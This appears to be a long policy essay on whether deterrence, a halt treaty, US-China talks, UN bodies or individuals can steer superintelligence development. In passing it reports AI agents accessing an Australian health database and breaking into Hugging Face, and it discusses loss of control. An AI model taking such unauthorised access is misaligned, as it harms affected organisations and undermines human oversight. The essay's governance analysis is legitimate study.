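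The threat also has to succeed very often. Let p be the chance that the rival detects the project and disables it in time, V the value of success to the state that tries, and C its loss if an attack destroys the project. Trying is a bad bet only if pC is greater than (1 − p)V, which means

p > V / (V + C)

If success is worth nine times what an attack would destroy, the rival must be able to stop the project more than 90% of the time to deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that superintelligence would bring dominance, which makes the value of success, V, enormous and deterrence hard. They can reply that C, the damage from an attack, includes the highest steps of their escalation ladder, up to a wider war. A larger C lowers the success rate the rival needs, but it also makes the threat more terrible to carry out and therefore less believable.

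Timing is another weakness. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, questioned the comparison with MAD in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under MAD, a state that can survive a first strike and retaliate has no need to attack early. A state that relies on MAIM has to strike before its rival finishes. In a crisis, both sides would feel pressure to act on incomplete information. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay if the developer has copied the weights to another site and can rent more chips.

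Some governments would surely try to sabotage a rival's bid, and a company planning a secret project should expect this. But the claim that mutual fear would produce a stable peace is doubtful.

Wang has since become chief AI officer at Meta, one of the companies in the race. VOA reported that he published an essay on 22 November 2026 saying he found it "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. He called on AI researchers to leave the "default path".

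### A treaty to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to proceed safely. Everyone would still be able to use today's AI.

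The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin, and about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. The draft allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring, and it caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP.

A limit on training is useless if people can train in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to around 1.7 million H100s by Epoch AI's tentative estimate, could reach it in under half an hour if they were all used for one run.

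Better algorithms would gradually make both limits too loose. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. This is probably the most intrusive part of the plan. Inspectors would have to monitor what scientists work on, which is harder than counting chips because a useful idea can be short enough to write on a whiteboard.

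The exit terms are unusually strict. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to prove that it could no longer build dangerous AI. Under supervision, it would hand over or permanently disable its large stocks of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it would remain a legitimate target for the coalition's "protective actions", which range from sanctions to sabotage and, in extreme cases, armed force.

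MIRI's terms for withdrawal are severe because of the history of nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Under MIRI's terms, it would have had to give up its equipment when it withdrew. But North Korea was a small, poor country, and the terms would be far harder to impose on the United States or China. Nobody could make either of them hand over its chips without risking the kind of war that MIRI's treaty is supposed to prevent.

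This plan also depends on threats to data centres. It improves on MAIM by having everyone agree beforehand on what would trigger an attack and by giving inspectors the right to look for it. But it would sacrifice much more, because it would hold back useful systems along with dangerous ones. People who think superintelligence is decades away, or probably safe, will find that sacrifice absurd, while those who share MIRI's view of the danger will think MAIM relies far too much on luck.

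Scher and colleagues believe their limits would be technically sufficient if states adopted them now, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. Whether inspectors could enforce the limits is disputed.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have done much less than either plan requires. In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, set a modest precedent by agreeing that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

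Trump and Xi discussed the subject at their Washington summit in September 2026. American and Chinese officials had "just held their first AI dialogue", according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. That can only mean the first under Trump, because Biden's officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Trump didn't raise expectations before the summit, saying of SI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and claiming that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that AI's development should always remain under human control.

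On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries had also agreed to create a communication channel for super intelligence incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said both sides would use the term "super intelligence", but China's State Council then published its own version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

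The channel's purpose, which matters more than its name, remained vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested some incidents that might qualify. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

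Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He argued that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep going. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said how much AI matters in their competition with each other.

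Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres.

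Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that before their talks Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk".

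But later that day, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reported. Back in Washington on 20 November, he promised "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ called this a new move for Trump and found no detail on what the guardrails would contain or when the countries would negotiate them.

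These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. Trump rejects rules that an international body would make for the United States, but may accept rules that he and Xi make for themselves. That is mildly encouraging for the view that great powers can steer AI, because a deal between two countries would cover most of the frontier. So far, though, only his statements have changed. In September he wanted to leave SI alone, and nothing he has announced since requires a company to do anything.

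In the most specific claim to come out of Shenzhen, Bessent said on CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and that the United States had to stay ahead in that competition.

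VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry reported only that the countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, without naming any limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Yet on the same day Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) noted.

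### What these steps oblige anyone to do

Read literally, the September announcements commit the two governments to one more conversation and a means of contacting each other. They do not limit any model, require any particular incident to be reported, or set a penalty for failing to report one.

The Shenzhen understanding is even looser. Neither government has defined a "major" operation or said how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or just the operation as a whole. A human who approves every AI recommendation within seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

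The effect of the understanding also depends on what the two armies would have done without it. Few generals want to give up the decision to start a major operation, so the promise may have barely restricted either side. It would restrict them more if it also covered the fast, small decisions in which autonomous weapons are most useful. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, seven weeks before Shenzhen.

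The enforceable rules between the United States and China are those the United States imposes on its own exporters. Nvidia needs a licence to sell China its H200, the best chip that Chinese buyers can legally get, and faces penalties if it sells without one. The United States adopted those rules to stay ahead of China, which never agreed to them.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation, and an incident channel could prevent a war if an AI agent attacked a power grid and the victim mistook it for a deliberate strike. But Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules that make their own AI companies report serious incidents. California has such a rule and New York will have one in January, but the companies report to the state. The milestones that the White House announced for its Accord don't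 include reporting to the federal government. The US government has therefore promised to warn China about incidents that American companies may have no federal duty to report.

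## The view that the United Nations can

If the United States and China agreed on joint guardrails for AI, the other 191 members of the United Nations would have to live with rules they had no part in writing. People who look to the UN think this would be unfair, and also unwise because a system that escapes its developer's control in one country can cause damage in any other. They want a process in which every government has a say, and they expect it to begin with scientific reports and meetings, long before anyone drafts a rule.

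The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out two obstacles: the United States and China are rivals, and private companies hold most of the capability. The UN has no authority over companies, so anything its members decide has to reach OpenAI or Alibaba through a national government.

### The UN's powers

The UN can most easily use its power to convene governments. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, which can call a meeting on almost any subject. Its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so a government can vote for one and then ignore it. The Assembly can also appoint experts to assess evidence, which gives governments that distrust each other a common set of facts but doesn't oblige them to act.

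The UN can also host negotiations on a treaty. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and most treaties let members leave. But it can close gaps that national laws leave open. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that if even one country has no rules for companies that make synthetic DNA, its suppliers can become a haven for buyers whom careful companies elsewhere would turn away. A treaty that every state joined and enforced would remove that haven. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that moves its training runs to avoid a law.

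The Security Council has much more power. It has 15 members, and its decisions can bind all 193 UN members, including those that oppose them. A binding decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. In 2004 the Council used this power to pass Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. No parliament had to ratify it. The Council could in principle pass a similar resolution requiring governments to stop AI developers on their territory from helping anyone make such weapons.

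But the Council can't use this power against a permanent member. It could forbid large training runs in 188 countries without their consent, but not in the United States or China.

### The case for a universal body

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can secure its own databases, but its regulators have little say over how an American company tests or contains its agents, so it can't do much about the source of the danger without help from the United States.

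Many countries have nowhere else to ask for that help. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) cites a UN report that found 118 countries were not party to any significant international initiative on AI governance. That is about 61% of the UN's members. Rich countries can raise their concerns in the G7 or the OECD, and China and the United States can raise theirs with each other.

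Supporters of the UN also argue that facts and norms have to come before rules, because governments rarely agree to limit something while they still dispute whether it is dangerous. Climate change offers some support for this. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 and adopted a framework treaty just four years later. But global emissions kept rising for decades, so shared science can lead quickly to a treaty without solving the problem.

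Governments are paying attention to AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier. In 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council that "the window is closing to shape AI" (UN News, *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, 2025).

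### The scientific panel

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the UN's new AI institutions to a 2024 report in which an advisory body recommended a scientific panel. The General Assembly created the panel the next year, along with an annual Global Dialogue. The resolution passed by consensus, with no country, including the United States, blocking it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel's central warning was that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The next report is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027.

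Four months is extremely fast for a body of this kind. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports, and its biodiversity counterpart takes three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that the older panels are slow partly because governments help set their questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. But a government that has approved a finding will struggle to dismiss it later, and the AI panel gave up some of this political commitment in return for speed.

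Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to keep it independent of technology companies, but four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American ones. This is a conflict of interest, though a panel with nobody from industry would know even less about the systems that companies keep private.

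That lack of knowledge is probably the panel's biggest weakness. Its job is to summarise existing research, so on frontier models it depends on what developers and outside testers choose to publish. But it can react quickly, because between annual reports it can issue short thematic briefs, which get less scientific scrutiny. In September it published one on the break-in at Hugging Face by agents built with OpenAI models. The panel concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably keep such agents under control, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Producing that finding took about two months, which would be impossible under the IPCC's procedures.

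### The Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns. The Dialogue has no power to make rules, and it mainly produced a record of governments' positions.

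Countries differed widely in their written statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and Türkiye and Japan didn't mention human rights. Ayalew and colleagues also found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace. The most promising common theme was universal access to the technology, along with the ability to set conditions on that access.

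Most UN members don't build frontier models, and many worry more about being left without AI than about someone else building it too fast. A UN body that gave every country an equal voice could therefore easily spread AI faster, even though some people hope the UN will slow down frontier AI. Faster spread would still shape AI's course by changing who uses it and for what, but it isn't what people who fear loss of control want.

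The AI for Good Global Commission, a second new body with a similar emphasis, is meant to widen access and build trust. The UN launched it in Geneva just after the Dialogue, and its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, noted that neither the American nor the Chinese government was represented, and that campaigners objected to the absence of civil society and academics. The commission is modelled on a UN broadband commission that started in 2010, and about a quarter of humanity is still offline after 15 years of that commission's advocacy.

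Technical standards may give the UN more influence. In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. Companies don't have to follow it, but ignoring it costs them money once a buyer demands compliance in a contract or a regulator writes the standard into law. China has understood this better than most. A Chinese state-backed academy is leading the effort to turn the ITU standard into a working system for testing models, while the chair of an ITU group on cybersecurity says Western executives often no longer know what the ITU is.

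The weakness of this route is that even with a standard for measuring models, someone with legal authority still has to decide how dangerous a model is allowed to be. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in Geneva that binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said getting 193 countries to agree was "almost impossible".

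### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

The Security Council first discussed the risks of AI in 2023, when China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first session focused on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them. France argued that the Council should address the subject because AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons.

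The witnesses from industry asked for more international oversight. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify that others keep their commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.

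Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies, after an attack like the one on his, to share the full record of what the agent did. Unlike some of the others, he thought the main danger was powerful AI in too few hands.

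A company risks little by asking for global rules when its own government has promised to block them. Altman and Amodei both told the Council that they would slow down when safety required it, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week or so since they called for the industry to pace itself. Both men may well have meant what they said, since a company that wants everyone to slow down together has an obvious reason not to slow down before the others.

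Britain and France accepted the companies' warnings. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said technology leaders had made it clear that governments couldn't rely on them to prevent catastrophe, and he agreed. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and called for an international framework.

The United States rejected this completely. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He argued partly on democratic grounds that elected representatives would regulate on Americans' behalf and that other countries should do the same for their own people, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He was happy for governments to share best practices, but saw no reason to pause development or put it under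 new global structures.

Kratsios has a point about accountability, since voters can remove a legislator but not an international official. His solution works less well for people outside the country where a developer is based. An Australian can't vote in American elections, and Australia's parliament can't inspect a data centre in Texas.

China sounded much more favourable to the UN. Ambassador Fu Cong called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China isn't opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But in his speech Fu also accused "certain major Powers" of using their monopoly to keep a technological edge, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony';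 US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A UN process that opened up access to technology would suit China well. China also risks little by supporting oversight that the United States is certain to veto, so nobody knows whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

Because the session was a briefing, no member had to vote. UN members don't agree that the Council should have a role in governing AI, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons probably has the best chance in the Council, since no permanent member would gain by letting terrorists have them.

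### The test of autonomous weapons

The UN's longest effort to regulate a use of AI concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human making the decision. Countries have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. (Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called 2026 the fourteenth year of talk. Counting from 2014, it is the thirteenth.)

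The members of that treaty decide by consensus, so a single country can stop everyone else. Suppose each of *n* countries would accept a given text with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they all accept is

P = pⁿ

With *p* = 99% and *n* = 128, that comes to about 28%, so a text that almost every country likes would still fail nearly three times out of four. Real governments influence one another, and in Geneva everyone knows in advance who is likely to object, but the formula shows why adding members to a consensus body makes agreement much harder.

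At a 2021 review conference, Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, according to newstes.ru's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021), a Russian summary of a Reuters report. The members agreed only to keep talking. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) said that countries, most notably those three and Israel, had used the consensus rule to block proposals to negotiate a binding agreement.

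Supporters then went to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold its own meeting on the subject, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. Officials from 96 countries attended that meeting in May 2025, and more than 120 countries now support negotiating a treaty. Guterres and the head of the Red Cross had asked for a legally binding agreement by 2026.

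Late in 2026, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the Geneva conference on killer robots open negotiations on an accord. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Activists blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States, for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might see the glass as half empty.

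Defenders of the UN can fairly blame the consensus rule for much of this. But dropping the rule would solve only part of the problem, because the General Assembly could adopt a treaty by majority vote and Russia and the United States could then decline to join. Both voted against a much milder step in December 2025, when the Assembly decided by 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges about military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

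The same press release reports that the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, and that four of the five permanent members (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted against. Yet the United States had agreed with China in 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution also looked forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which may explain some of the opposition. Still, great powers seem sometimes to agree with each other on a principle that they won't accept from the UN.

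The weapons talks are an imperfect guide to frontier AI. Frontier training needs enormous data centres, whereas a small factory can make autonomous drones, so compliance with rules on frontier AI should be easier to check. But the commercial stakes are far higher in frontier AI, and the United States hasn't agreed that it's a suitable subject for global rules.

### Whether treaties change what states do

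Supporters of the UN could get a treaty and still be disappointed by it. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) pooled decades of research on what treaties achieve. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects among 24,096 records from 11 databases, according to Steven Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

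Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not, and some may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* highlighted the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the review linked to a rise in child labour.

Of the treaty features that negotiators could change, Hoffman and colleagues also found that only an enforcement mechanism seemed able to make the weaker kinds of treaty more effective. Poirier and Hoffman draw the same lesson for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team had announced in 2016, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare policy fields and enforcement mechanisms, so it probably didn't find these patterns by searching for something to report.

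One result in favour of the UN's approach is that the treaties that worked did so mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour, and less through slow legal processes. People hope the panel and the Dialogue will do roughly the same for AI.

There are good reasons not to read the review as proof that an AI treaty would fail:

- Nobody can assign countries to treaties at random. If governments mostly join treaties they would have obeyed anyway, the studies make treaties look too effective. If governments write treaties mainly for the hardest problems, the studies make them look too weak.
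- Many studies compare members with non-members. If a treaty changes behaviour everywhere, because non-members adopt its norms too, such a comparison will find little or no effect.
- The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and 224 studies cover a tiny share of them. An average also says little about the exceptional cases, such as the treaty that protects the ozone layer.
- Enforcement might not be what makes the difference. States may accept penalties only when they already intend to comply.

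Researchers don't agree on what makes a treaty "effective". *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of work on environmental treaties, says that some analysts ask whether a treaty solved the problem, while others look at more limited outputs and outcomes. It also distinguishes "benign" problems, where governments want the same thing, from "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. Keeping AI-designed viruses from terrorists is a fairly benign problem, but limiting frontier training is malign because the country in the lead would give up the most.

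Trade treaties may work because countries can retaliate against violations. If one country raises its tariffs illegally, the others can raise theirs, and exporters in the first country complain to their own government. An AI treaty would need something similar, such as a rule that members who cheat lose access to chips or markets. Few countries other than the United States and China have a large enough chip supply or market to make such a threat on their own.

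### A climate panel or an atomic agency

People who want the UN to do more usually model their proposals on one of two existing bodies. The UN's scientific panel already resembles the IPCC, and it needs fairly little from the great powers, which have to let their scientists take part and refrain from attacking the results. But to report anything new about frontier models, the panel would need the US and Chinese governments to make companies hand over private data.

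The other model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments declare their nuclear material to it, inspectors check the declarations, and the agency can report violations to the Security Council. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres called for regulating AI much like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). An atomic agency for AI would presumably ask states to declare large computing clusters and training runs, and send inspectors.

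Such an agency would first need a rule for what to inspect. Governments are beginning to agree on one, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. South Korea's AI law uses about 10^26 FLOP of computing as a reference point, California's law uses the same number, and a Chinese framework puts its top tier near that level.

Access is much harder. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised never to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, allow inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same arrangement would inspect almost every country except those that train frontier models. To be useful, it would need the United States and China to accept compulsory inspections, which they have never done for their nuclear weapons,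 and to let foreign inspectors into buildings that hold their companies' trade secrets. Even then, either country could veto any punishment by the Security Council.

A more modest agency could collect and publish reports of AI incidents without inspecting anything. Altman, Amodei and Bengio all asked the Council for some form of incident reporting. The agency would need Washington and Beijing only to agree on a definition of an incident and set domestic reporting rules, which their own incident channel also needs. The reports wouldn't stop a dangerous model, but they could help other governments fix a weakness before the next attack.

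Time is a problem for any of these plans. Negotiators can move faster by starting with a general treaty and adding specific obligations later. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* explains that the World Health Organization's tobacco convention took this approach. But the convention's protocol on illicit trade, adopted in 2012, came into force only in 2018. At the recent pace, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double more than fifteen times in six years, so negotiators would have to write rules for systems they can't yet picture.

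### Starting without all 193

A common reply is that willing countries needn't wait for the rest. If each member has the same 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance of consensus rises from 28% with 128 members to 93% with seven. A small group could agree on tests for new models, share reports of incidents and refuse to buy systems that fail the tests. Other countries could join later.

Smaller groups of countries are already taking up AI. The G7 invited the heads of frontier companies to its summit in Évian in June 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), and Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the UN might eventually bring such coalitions and the US–China talks together.

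The weapons talks suggest a reason for caution. After they failed in 2021, a campaigner expected countries such as Austria or New Zealand to start negotiating outside the UN. Five years later, both were still in Geneva, asking the same conference to start negotiations. They could have written a treaty with like-minded states at any time. Canada and others wrote a landmine treaty that way in 1997, and more than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

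The missing members would matter even more for frontier AI. According to the scientific panel's figures, a treaty that every country except the United States and China joined would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Its members could still set conditions for selling AI to their own citizens, as the European Union does, and a developer would lose more sales by leaving their combined market than by leaving the EU's. But like the EU's rules, theirs would have one main limitation, because they wouldn't cover what a company builds and uses elsewhere.

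World trade is the most encouraging precedent for starting small. Twenty-three countries signed the first general agreement on tariffs in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has more than 160 members. But the original 23 included the United States, by far the largest economy of the time, while a coalition on AI would currently have to start without it.

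## The view that individuals can

The United States stays outside global rules on AI partly because of who holds office there. President Trump, for example, scrapped the reporting duty that President Biden placed on developers. People who believe that individuals can shape AI see this as typical, because a country or company acts only when particular people in it decide to, and very few people make the main decisions about frontier AI.

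A chief executive and a voter influence advanced AI in such different ways that it makes little sense to ask whether individuals in general can shape its course.

### Who has a chance

The heads of AI companies have the most direct control. They decide how much to spend on a training run, which tests a model must pass and when to release it. Some are almost impossible to overrule. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta. In 2022, the leaders of two companies faced much the same choice and decided differently. Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready by that summer but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, which set off such a race.

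Researchers can't tell companies what to do, but companies may copy their ideas. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Most large developers later used versions of this method to make their models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It also made the models much better products, which brought more money into the race to build advanced AI. So a researcher can have a lot of influence without being able to control its effects.

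Employees who act together can do what none of them could do alone, because a company can replace one engineer in a few months but not several hundred.

Officials can turn a personal judgement into an order. In mid-2026 the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Few published rules governed these decisions, so they depended a great deal on who the officials were.

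Funders matter most when nobody else will pay. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. The company could now easily raise that sum elsewhere, so the same investment today would change very little. A funder is more likely to have this kind of influence today by supporting a small research group that tests other companies' models.

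Citizens have the least power individually, since one vote almost never decides an election, but they can sue. In August 2025 the parents of a Californian teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Within five weeks the company had launched parental controls. OpenAI may already have been planning them, but the lawsuit and the publicity gave it a strong reason to hurry.

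### The replaceability objection

The same objection applies to all these examples. However important a person's job, she has no leverage if a successor would have done exactly the same.

Suppose a researcher leaves a company. Let q be the probability that the company finds a successor, d the amount by which the successor's results fall short of hers, and D the shortfall if the job stays empty. Her leverage is then

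L = q·d + (1 − q)·D

Here is an example with invented numbers. The researcher tests models before release and finds 30 of every 100 serious faults. The company has an 80% chance of finding a successor, who would find 24. If it finds nobody, her colleagues will find 10 of the faults without her. So d is 6, D is 20, and

L = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.8

Her presence adds about nine to the number of faults found per hundred, far fewer than the 30 she finds herself. Almost half of those nine come from the one-in-five chance that nobody else would fill her job.

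A person has no influence only if someone else would certainly take their place and produce the same results. Ordinary work on making models more capable may come close to this, because rich companies attract many qualified applicants and several people tend to make the same discovery at about the same time. People have more influence in jobs that need rare skills or leave a lot to personal judgement.

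When many people leave a company at once, successors become harder to find, and if the most worried employees leave first, the people willing to replace them will probably worry less. A large walkout can therefore have a much larger effect than the same departures would have separately, but it can also leave the company with fewer people who care about safety.

People sometimes defend working on a dangerous project by saying that someone else would do it anyway. This can be a reasonable defence, but anyone who uses it can't also claim to do much good there unless she would make different choices from her replacement.

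### What happened when national leaders died

The best general evidence on whether successors are interchangeable comes from *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005), which studied whether a country's economic growth changes when its leader does.

Jones and Olken compared growth before and after leaders died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of those deaths doesn't depend on the economy. Other changes of leader can depend on it, since voters tend to re-elect presidents in a boom and coups are rarer when growth is high. They left out assassinations, which can have political causes. That gave them 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000.

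For each death they compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after. On average, growth neither rose nor fell. But the changes in both directions were larger than normal ups and downs would explain. Their measure of this, J, compares the variance of these changes with the variance expected if leaders had no effect. In simplified form,

J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

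T is the number of years on each side of the leader's death, and σ is the size of ordinary yearly swings in growth. θ is how much a leader one standard deviation better than average adds to annual growth, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and that of the next.

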